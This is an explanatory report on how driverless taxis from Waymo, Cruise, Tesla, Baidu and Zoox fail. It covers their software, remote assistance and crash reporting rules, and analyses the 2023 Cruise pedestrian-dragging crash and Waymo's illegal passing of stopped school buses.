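# How driverless taxis fail in unusual road situations

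## How a driverless taxi decides, and who helps it when it cannot

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver in the car. An automated driving system, made up of sensors, computers and software, does all the driving. The passenger hails the car through an app, and the car drives to the pickup point, the destination and then its next job. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, opened the first such service to the general public in the Phoenix area in 2020. People still charge and clean the cars, answer questions that the software sends to an office, and fetch cars that cannot continue.

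### Who runs the cars

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. Its fleet has grown from about 700 cars early in 2025 to nearly 4,000 in 15 metropolitan areas, with some 500,000 paid trips a week, according to the Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a New York Times article from August 2026. The company wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, based on trip data published by the state's utilities regulator. Nearly half of Waymo's miles there are now driven without a passenger, so total mileage is a better measure of time spent in traffic than of taxi service.

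Apollo Go, the robotaxi arm of the Chinese search company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October 2026. Service ranges from testing only to fully driverless rides, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026). In Wuhan, long its largest driverless area, Baidu suspended rides at the end of March. In November it was still preparing a staged return, though riders had been able to hail cars in some outer districts since August. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports that Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter and more than 390 million in all, but the total includes driving with staff on board. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) puts the fully driverless distance at more than 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) and the fleet at more than 1,000 cars as of the second-quarter results. The nearest Waymo figure is more than 200 million driverless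 miles, from the title of its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), published in August.

Tesla is growing fast from a small base, but its figures need careful reading. It began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with an employee on board as a monitor. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that its cars had driven one million miles without a monitor by 3 September 2026. Three months later the company announced ten million "autonomous" miles but, as Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, did not say whether that included supervised driving. A crowd-sourced count finds more than 1,300 vehicles, including the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, estimates that in late October Waymo was still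 driving about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationally.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs a smaller service with purpose-built vehicles under a federal exemption. Its size is hard to establish. Zoox's early 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey gives no fleet or trip figures (in a collection of company letters that opens with Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that was once Waymo's main American rival, no longer operates. It took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

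### One decision: passing a double-parked van

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a delivery van stopped in the right-hand lane of a two-way city street. Engineers usually divide the robotaxi's task into perception (finding what is around the car), prediction (forecasting what those things will do) and planning (choosing what the car does). Waymo has published the most about its software, so its cars are the best example.

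The car must first sense its surroundings. Waymo's current generation carries 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and external microphones for sirens, according to ByteByteGo. Lidar measures distance by bouncing laser light off surfaces, which gives the van's exact shape and position. Cameras pick up colour and writing, including the van's hazard lights and the traffic signal beyond it. Radar measures speed and works through fog and heavy rain. The car also has to work out where it is, with the help of a detailed stored map of lanes, kerbs and signals. Waymo treats that map as a "prior", a starting assumption that live sensor data can overrule. The van isn't on the map, so the car has to detect it with its sensors.

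Perception turns the measurements into objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network, the sensor fusion encoder, that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. Its output includes labelled objects and embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network has learned in training. The embeddings matter because a van waiting in a queue and a van whose driver has gone to deliver a parcel can have the same outline, position and speed (zero), and differ only in small cues such as flashing hazard lights, an open rear door or empty road ahead. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told the newsletter Understanding AI that nobody can simply list the variables a good driver needs (*Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

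A slower network runs alongside the fast one. It is a vision-language model, trained on both images and text, which Waymo built with Google's Gemini and then tuned on driving data. It interprets the scene as a whole. In Waymo's example, the lane beside a burning vehicle may be physically clear, but the model can send a signal that favours turning round. This kind of model is too slow for moment-to-moment control and poor at judging exact positions, so its signals serve only as hints.

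Both networks feed a third, the world decoder, which handles prediction and planning together. For the van, it would have to predict whether the driver is about to pull out, whether someone may step from behind the open door, and whether an oncoming car will leave room. It also generates candidate trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point along it, such as waiting behind the van or edging out to pass it. A separate validation layer then checks the proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. The cycle repeats many times a second, so a taxi that has begun to pull out can still drop back when a cyclist appears.

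### What the software learned and what people wrote

Engineers train Waymo's three networks "end to end", so when the decoder makes a bad choice in training, the correction passes back through it into the two networks that feed it. The full-size models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. It also trains the driving software by trial and error in simulation, and uses another model, the Critic, to search driving logs for poor behaviour. Engineers turn what the Critic finds into new training examples, test the result in simulation and release it to the fleet. The Express Tribune's *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) describes a similar approach at Baidu, which trains its cars using a model called Apollo World.

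Written rules now play a mainly peripheral role. The validation layer applies traffic law and physical limits, and the map supplies fixed facts about the street. But Waymo calls the validation layer "AI-based" and has not disclosed how much of it consists of explicit rules. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the published descriptions whether a given manoeuvre broke a written rule in the software or whether no such rule existed.

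Tesla dropped its older hand-built code a few years ago for a single network that goes from camera images to driving commands. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that separate modules had been easier to debug, but said that writing human values into code had proved very hard. Waymo is more concerned with verification. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. If a system lists the objects it detects along the way, engineers can check whether a van was on the list, but a single network gives them less to inspect. Understanding AI suspects that both camps exaggerate the difference for their own audiences. That seems right about how the cars learn, but the intermediate outputs are very useful to anyone investigating a failure.

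### Where the cars may drive, and how they stop

A robotaxi drives only within limits that its operator and regulators set in advance. These limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, cover the map area, road types, weather and sometimes hours. Operators expand the area in steps. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week, according to Lambert's (2026) *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Operators can also tighten the limits. Waymo took its cars off freeways for part of the summer of 2026 while it wrote a software fix, then returned them to freeways in four areas. In China, city permits determine which roads robotaxis can use, whether they can charge fares and how many cars can operate.

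When the car can no longer drive safely, for example because a sensor has failed or the weather is outside its limits, it makes a fallback stop. Engineers call the end state a minimal risk condition. The stop is usually pictured as pulling over to the kerb, which Zoox and Waymo both say their cars can do with no connection to the office. The standard definition, from the standards body SAE International, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so a car halted in the middle of a lane can qualify. The definition is based mainly on the risk of a collision and does not count the delay to a fire engine waiting behind.

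Many stops are less final. Waymo (2023) acknowledged that its cars may slow or stop in unfamiliar situations if that seems safest. A stop behind the van might last a few seconds, until the oncoming lane clears. If the car remains stopped, staff can drive out to it, take the wheel and, as Waymo promises its riders, finish the trip. Police officers and firefighters can also switch a Waymo to manual and move it themselves, a feature the company added at their request.

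### Remote assistance

Remote assistance is the step between waiting and sending someone to the car. People in an office answer the car's questions or suggest a path, usually without steering it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how this works. When the software encounters something ambiguous, such as an odd row of cones, it sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. A staff member sees live camera images and a three-dimensional view of what the car has detected, and can rewind the recording. The staff member can then mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a path. In one of Waymo's examples, the path uses a private driveway, which its cars normally avoid, to make room for a truck on a blocked street. The driving system checks the suggestion against its sensor data and may delay or reject it.

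The car keeps control of steering and braking while remote staff help it. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that the average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds" and that the software resolves most of its questions before anyone replies. Requests range from checking whether a cabin is clean to finding a way around an obstacle. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions and dealings with the police. Waymo has one tool for moving a car directly, which takes it off a high-speed road onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. Zoox's staff can suggest a path but cannot drive the car.

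Tesla goes further by letting its staff, as a last resort, take over a car that is stationary or nearly so and drive it at up to 10 mph. According to the commentary Changing Lanes, the Chinese operators Baidu and WeRide also let staff drive cars remotely. If so, "remote assistance" covers quite different jobs at different companies, and it helps to know which one was in use before blaming the software or the staff.

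Staffing gives a rough idea of how much remote help is available. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars and 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one person for every 43 cars, or at most about one and three-quarter minutes of staff time per ride. This is too few people to drive the fleet remotely, but enough to answer several short questions on every trip. They would have little spare capacity if hundreds of cars sent requests at once.

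The car normally has to request help, so adding more staff would not solve the problem of cars that fail to do so. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in driverless-car safety, told the New York Times that the cars often don't recognise that they are in trouble, and so never request help.

### The Senate inquiry of 2026

How often the cars request help is not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Markey put 14 questions to seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, on 3 February 2026, and that all seven declined to give the rate. Waymo argued that the figure is a trade secret and that a raw count would mislead because so many requests resolve themselves. The second argument is a reason to publish the number of requests sent and the number of answers that changed what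 the car did, both of which Markey had requested.

The report also criticises Waymo for placing about half its remote staff in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Its concern about signal delay is less convincing. Waymo gave a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from those abroad, and the report compares such figures with research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous. The report concedes that no one has established a dangerous threshold for staff who answer questions while the car brakes for itself. These staff also take seconds to read the scene and reply, which is far longer than the 100-millisecond difference between the centres.

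A more troubling point for the companies is the report's doubt about their common assurance that a car will reject bad advice. That doubt is based on a case in which federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after remote staff gave it a wrong answer. A car can use its own sensors to check a suggested path for obstacles, but it has much less to check an answer against when the question was about what a scene means, because it could not work that out alone. On 31 March Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance across the industry.

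## How to trace a failure to its cause

To a bystander, a robotaxi stopped across a junction looks much the same whether it has lost its data link, failed to notice a gap in traffic or is waiting for an answer from remote staff. To tell these causes apart, an investigator has to gather the records, put the events on a timeline and examine each decision the car made. The best-documented case is a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise paid for a technical investigation and published much of it.

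### What each kind of evidence can show

A recall filing is usually the most reliable public document. It gives dates, the number of cars, the software concerned and the remedy. But the company writes it, and the cause is often its weakest part. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause, which Waymo left blank in two filings in 2026. The chronology in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on floodwater, helps narrow down the cause. It records that the car detected water that might be impassable and carried on at reduced speed, but Waymo did not explain why it kept going. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones, the company wrote that its cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. Nobody outside Waymo can tell how many of the incidents had each cause, even from the remedy, because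 the new software addresses both.

Investigators' reports go deeper because investigators can see the car's internal data. The engineering firm Exponent inspected the Cruise car, went through its recordings frame by frame and interviewed engineers. Its analysis is an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. Cruise hired both firms. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and could not guarantee that it was complete, and the public version is heavily redacted. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators. The legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that General Motors was also a client of the law firm, and that its internal discussions are missing from the report. Koopman (2024) advises readers in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* to assume that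 both firms presented Cruise as favourably as they could. If so, their findings against Cruise deserve more weight than those that clear it.

Government investigators can demand internal records but may publish little of what they learn. NHTSA opened its Cruise inquiry after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on pedestrians, then obtained 2,759 internal reports from the company. Yet NHTSA's two-page closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), mostly quotes Cruise's description of the defect.

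Company statements are good evidence of what a company chose to disclose and when, but an early statement can omit the failure even if every sentence in it is accurate. In its press statement, issued about three and a half hours after the crash, Cruise blamed the Nissan and left out the dragging. Cruise maintains that the staff who wrote the statement did not yet know about it. According to Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise's senior leaders did know by 6:45 that morning and decided not to change the statement. Cruise also left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA, and first included it in the 30-day report, on 2 November.

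City and fire department logs record when a crew arrived, how long a street was blocked, and whom the car delayed, but they are much less useful for finding causes. San Francisco's firefighters knew that the woman was trapped and how badly she was hurt, but they had not seen the Nissan hit her. Cruise's managers knew about the Nissan that night, but apparently not that their car had dragged her.

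Bystander video is often the first footage available, and it can contradict a company's account of where a car stopped or how long it stayed there. But it usually begins after the decision that matters, and it cannot show what the car detected. Footage from the car can also leave out important events if it is cut short. The Cruise car sent the office a 3-second clip and then a 14-second one, neither of which showed the dragging, but the 45-second version with nine camera views did. When reviewing a clip, it helps to ask when the full recording starts and ends.

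### What operators have to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, sets the main federal duty to report crashes. It applies if the automated driving system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag opens, or if a truck tows a vehicle away. It must report lesser crashes by the middle of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved, or if the robotaxi hit another vehicle or an object. A robotaxi that touches nothing can still count as involved if its driving contributed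 to someone else's collision.

A robotaxi that holds up an ambulance for ten minutes usually hits nothing, so the order requires no report. It also requires none when a car circles a car park, enters a closed lane without touching anything or narrowly misses a police officer. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA spoke of a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The crash reports cover only the incidents that ended in a collision. For the rest, NHTSA depends on complaints, news reports and its own inquiries.

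In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It said its reporting order was meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. It also rejected requests for independent checks on the reports because these would delay them. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will reopen the argument over these decisions.

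The state motor vehicle agencies' association, AAMVA (2026), had objected that minor crashes can be the first sign of a systematic fault. It overstated how many crashes would go unreported, because it assumed that a crash must meet both the damage threshold and the other criteria, when meeting any one of them is enough. Still, if a robotaxi brakes for no reason and another car bumps it from behind, causing $800 of damage and no injury, the company need not report it. The carmakers' trade group, Auto Innovators (2026), wanted less reporting. It asked NHTSA to drop crashes with under $1,000 of damage altogether and to cut the 30-second window to five seconds. It also complained, with some justification, that the data don't include mileage.

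The published reports may lack three of the entries most useful for finding a cause, because companies can ask NHTSA to withhold them. These are the software version, the written narrative, and whether the car was inside its approved operating limits.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits driverless operation, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) permits companies to charge for rides. At the time of the Cruise crash, the DMV's testing rules required a report within ten days of any collision that caused injury or any amount of damage. Both agencies can also ask for more information. The CPUC sent Cruise a request for information three days after the crash, and the DMV asked for fuller video eight days after it. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit. A regulator that controls a permit can also ask about events that crash reports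 don't cover, but it has to hear of them first.

### Five questions for each decision

Exponent decided that the San Francisco crash was too complex to have a single root cause, so it looked for the cause of each event in the sequence. The same approach works for a stalled taxi or a car in floodwater. An investigator divides the incident into the decisions the car made and asks these questions about each one, in order.

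| Question | Cause it can reveal | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system detect what mattered, and in the right place? | Perception failure | Sensor recordings and the list of tracked objects |
| Did it work out what those objects meant together? | Interpretation failure | Predicted paths and any label for the whole scene |
| Which rule won? | Priority failure | Records of the options the planning software compared |
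| Was stopping or waiting the intended response? | Cautious stop | Design documents and behaviour in similar cases |
| Did people, data links or fleet operations fail? | Support failure | Timed requests, replies and connection records |

Checking in this order prevents some common mistakes. A system cannot interpret an object it never detected, and it is a mistake to blame how the software ranks its rules when it had the facts wrong. A cautious stop is not necessarily a fault, since engineers may have intended it, but that does not excuse the result if the stop delayed a fire engine.

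Interpretation and priority failures are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose a car drives into a lane closed by cones. If its records show that it had marked the lane as closed, it gave priority to the wrong rule. If they list the cones but no closure, it failed to interpret them. A network trained end to end may keep no such record, so even the company may struggle to tell which failure occurred. In that case, the accurate entry is "undetermined". For the floodwater recall, the public evidence rules out a complete failure to detect the water, but not an interpretation or priority failure.

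### The Cruise crash, decision by decision

At about 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car and the Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both started across Market Street towards an empty crosswalk on the far side. Moments later the woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking, and 2.9 seconds later the Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph.

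#### Braking too late

The car had tracked the woman for more than 35 seconds and still correctly labelled her as a pedestrian when the Nissan struck her. It had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked only whether either path would cross the car's own, not whether the two might hit each other. This was an interpretation failure, because the system had detected both and predicted their movements but did not use this information to anticipate the collision.

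The driverless taxi's perception then also failed. It tracked the pedestrian only intermittently after the Nissan hit her, and last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her itself. The taxi braked because it detected something in the road ahead, but it sent the command only a quarter of a second before impact.

Whether the Cruise car could have stopped in time is disputed. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. Cruise went further, writing in a blog post that its car "unavoidably" struck her. Yet Exponent also calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car's impact would have prevented contact. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds earlier than that, so it is hard to see why a system that reacted to that collision would have braked too late. The comparison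 with human drivers is more favourable to Cruise. Exponent allowed a driver two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and just over one second to brake, a total of 3.1 to 4.2 seconds, and only 2.9 were available.

Koopman also identifies an earlier mistake. The robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She was, but California law requires drivers to slow for someone in a crosswalk, and the extra speed left less time to react.

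#### Driving on with her underneath

After hitting the woman, the car braked to a halt, stood still for less than a tenth of a second, and set off again. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

The dragging began with a perception failure in which Cruise's software misjudged the woman's position. To work out which side of the car had been hit, the software used the objects it had been tracking just before the impact. By then the car's own body hid most of her from the lidars. They detected only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore recorded a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over to the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The software had also stopped classifying her as a person,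 but this made no difference because it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person when choosing how to respond to a collision.

Next, the software failed to interpret the evidence it had. A pedestrian had vanished from tracking within feet of a car that had just hit her, the robotaxi had registered a collision, and one of its wheels had run over something. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the robotaxi's movement, but the software detected them only briefly and neither labelled nor tracked them. When her body held back a wheel and made it spin, the software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault in the car and stopped the car for that reason. Without this mistaken diagnosis, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have checked before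 driving on.

On the narrow definition this was not a priority failure, because the software applied the rule for a side impact to what it had recorded as one. A map error made things worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, as the rule required, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software moved the car to find another place to stop. Koopman objects to the rule itself, arguing that a car that has hit something it presumes to be a person should not move until someone in the office has looked. If he is right, the mistake was one of priorities after all, but Cruise's engineers made it in advance by ranking a clear road above staying still. He suggests that public anger over earlier Cruise cars blocking traffic may have influenced that choice, which is plausible but unproven.

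The dragging came from the car's fallback manoeuvre, a pull-over meant to reach a minimal risk condition, not from a cautious stop. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and told NHTSA that, with the new software, the car would have stayed where it was.

The remote staff could not have prevented the car from setting off, because it was already moving when they connected, within about five seconds of the impact. It is less clear what they could have done after that. Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation never established exactly what they saw. In an earlier internal review, one operator described seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet, and another described seeing the car already pulling over. By the time Quinn Emanuel learned of these accounts, Cruise had laid off many staff. One operator declined an interview and the other never replied, according to Luu.

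Support also failed afterwards. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, but a bystander did. Staff first classed the crash as minor. These failures delayed Cruise's understanding of what happened, but they did not cause the dragging. The main cause was a perception failure about where the pedestrian was. The interpretation failure kept the car moving, and the rule and the map error contributed.

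### Functional insufficiency and "corner cases"

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the harm in the Cruise case. Koopman describes the case as one of "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design or abilities fall short. The standard distinguishes an insufficient specification, where engineers asked for the wrong behaviour or left something out, from insufficient performance, where the technology cannot do what they asked. Either becomes dangerous when a triggering condition occurs on the road. In San Francisco the condition was a person low on the ground and close to the bumper. The car's poor estimate of her position was a performance problem, and if Koopman is right, the rule that let it move without a human check was a specification problem.

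The term "functional insufficiency" is useful because it rules out the common defence that nothing was broken. NHTSA has also used it about robotaxis at emergency scenes. But it is too broad to identify a cause by itself, because it can cover perception, interpretation and priority failures, as well as a cautious stop that engineers specified badly.

Academic researchers have mostly classified the unusual situations, which they call "corner cases", rather than the failures. *Systematization of Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein et al., 2020) proposes five levels for camera-based systems, running roughly from simple to complex. At the pixel level, the image is faulty, for instance because of glare or dirt on the lens. The domain level covers a change of setting, such as a new country or unfamiliar weather, and the object level covers things the system has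 never learned. At the scene level, familiar objects appear in an odd place or in unusual numbers. The scenario level covers events that become unusual only as they unfold over time. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker et al., 2021) extends the scheme to lidar and radar and adds a "method layer" for cases that are difficult because of the learned model or its training data, regardless of how the street looks to a person.

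These schemes help engineers decide what to test, but they cannot replace the five questions, because two cars can encounter the same row of cones and fail for different reasons. The San Francisco crash belongs at the scenario level, since a pedestrian, a Nissan and a crosswalk are all ordinary and only the sequence of events was strange. That classification does not show whether the car lost track of the pedestrian, misinterpreted the collision or followed a bad rule.

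Calling an event a corner case can also make it easier to dismiss. Koopman reports that Cruise employees described tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as an "insane hypothetical". The chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" to justify keeping the fleet on the road. The crash may well have been rare, but all 950 cars were running software with the same defect.

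## Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, the driver switches on flashing red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on the left side of the bus. Many buses also extend a crossing control arm, a bar at the front bumper that keeps children from walking where the driver may not see them. Texas, where most of the documented robotaxi cases happened, requires other drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped while they are on. Traffic in both directions must stop, though the law firm Reyes Law notes an exception for divided highways. The rule applies even if no child is near and the road looks clear, so a violation is easy to recognise.

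On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passing the crossing control arm while children were getting off nearby, and drove away along the other side past the stop arm. A media report led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

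### Recall 25E084

Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) leaves the field for the cause blank, as do Waymo's two later filings, but unlike them it gives a fairly full explanation in the description of the defect.

Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This usually helps, for instance when a robotaxi is blocking a city bus that needs to pull out. The feature had been in the software for some time without causing trouble around school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. A car with this release would slow or stop for a school bus, but while it was yielding, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus or another priority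 vehicle. The software then moved the car out of the way while the school bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

In these cases the car perceived the bus at least well enough to yield to it. The new predictions then led to an interpretation failure, because the software treated a bus that was loading children as if it were waiting for the car to move. That mistake alone should have done no harm, since the law required the car to stay stopped even if it was in the way. But the software also ranked clearing the way above staying stopped. This priority failure is the main cause, and it was probably in the software before August, though the older predictions may never have triggered it.

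Waymo's remedy is new software that no longer ranks clearing the way above staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo also mentions other improvements around school buses, but does not say whether it corrected the predictions.

The first case known to Waymo also dates from 22 September, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. This may be the Atlanta event, but Waymo names no city and NHTSA describes a car that stopped. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release the correction as a hotfix, an update outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 citations that it linked to the fault,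 all dated between 25 September and 14 November.

Waymo's cars had been running the new software for more than three weeks when the company filed the December recall, so the filing itself did not change how the cars drove. The November update and the recall were the same fix, although Koopman counts them as two failed fixes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*.

### Violations that the recall may not explain

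The Austin Independent School District has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras film vehicles that pass while the stop arm is out. The district released videos of 19 Waymo violations, which FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates to between 19 August and 14 November. The district mails the registered owner a citation for each violation, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault in its recall. That fault therefore doesn't seem to explain at least seven of the 19 violations. It also can't explain any that happened before the August software release reached the cars.

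Koopman says many of the videos show cars that neither stop nor visibly slow down, and at least one shows a car that stops only when it is almost past the bus. Waymo's account covers cars that were "stopped or stopping", so it does not obviously fit these cases. The videos cannot show whether a car that never slows failed to detect the signals (a perception failure) or detected them without connecting them to a duty to stop (an interpretation failure).

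There is more than one possible explanation for the cars that stopped and then set off again. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that Waymos treat a school bus like a stop sign. At an ordinary stop sign a driver stops, checks the junction and goes, but the same sign on a bus means that the driver must wait. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, raises the possibility that software trained end to end might struggle with this kind of difference, because school buses are comparatively rare and have their own rules. An onlooker couldn't tell whether a car had set off for this reason or to get out of the bus's way. Waymo has the internal records, so its explanation deserves weight for the 12 cases the company says it covers.

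### The dispute in Austin

On 5 November, the day the hotfix began to reach its cars, Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) reported an average of 1.5 violations a week and five since Waymo's assurance. In one, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

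Those five violations were weaker evidence against the fix than the district thought. If all 19 videos date from 14 November or earlier, the five violations happened while Waymo was still installing the update, and the cars involved may have been running the old software. The violations still show that Waymo's assurance was premature.

NHTSA took up the district's letter within days. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of the agency's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped service at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district's police chief said Waymo did not share the district's assessment of the risk. Atlanta's school district has also asked Waymo not to offer rides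 when pupils are travelling to and from school (Education Week, 2026).

The stronger evidence that the update had not fully fixed the problem came on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo had finished installing it. A Waymo in Austin passed a school bus whose lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Neither outdated software nor lights that had just come on can explain the failure.

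Early that month the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed. Waymo described the session as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", in a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo probably suspected that its cars were also having trouble recognising the signals, since engineers who only needed to change which rule came first would have little use for new recordings of bus lights.

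Waymo defended its decision to keep operating by pointing out that human drivers pass stopped buses too. It told Axios that it believed the November update had made its cars better than people in these situations. Its public statement cited 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, but that figure doesn't measure how often its cars pass stopped buses illegally, which they can do without hitting anyone. Koopman also noticed that Waymo later said only that it was "invested in demonstrating" better performance than human drivers around school buses, not that it had achieved it.

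The district's police objected that human drivers learn from a fine. About 98% of the drivers they cited in the first term did not receive a second citation, while Waymo had received 24 by mid-January. This comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, which had about 200 cars in Austin, so each citation may have involved a different car. But the cars share the same software, so even after Waymo is fined, any of them may repeat the fault until engineers find and fix it.

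Koopman estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. But he compares violations per vehicle, and a robotaxi probably spends far more of the day on the road than a private car does. A fair test would compare violations per stopped bus encountered. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for its number of encounters, but the comparison would also need the rate for human drivers.

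Koopman is more persuasive about the alternatives to a shutdown. Waymo could have kept its cars away from scheduled bus stops at the scheduled times, put safety drivers in the cars during those hours, or programmed the cars to treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading. Any of these would have protected children with less disruption than eight hours without service, and none required Waymo to know the cause first.

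### The wrong answer of 12 January 2026

The most closely documented incident happened after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can only recommend changes, is examining it as case HWY26FH007 and has published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

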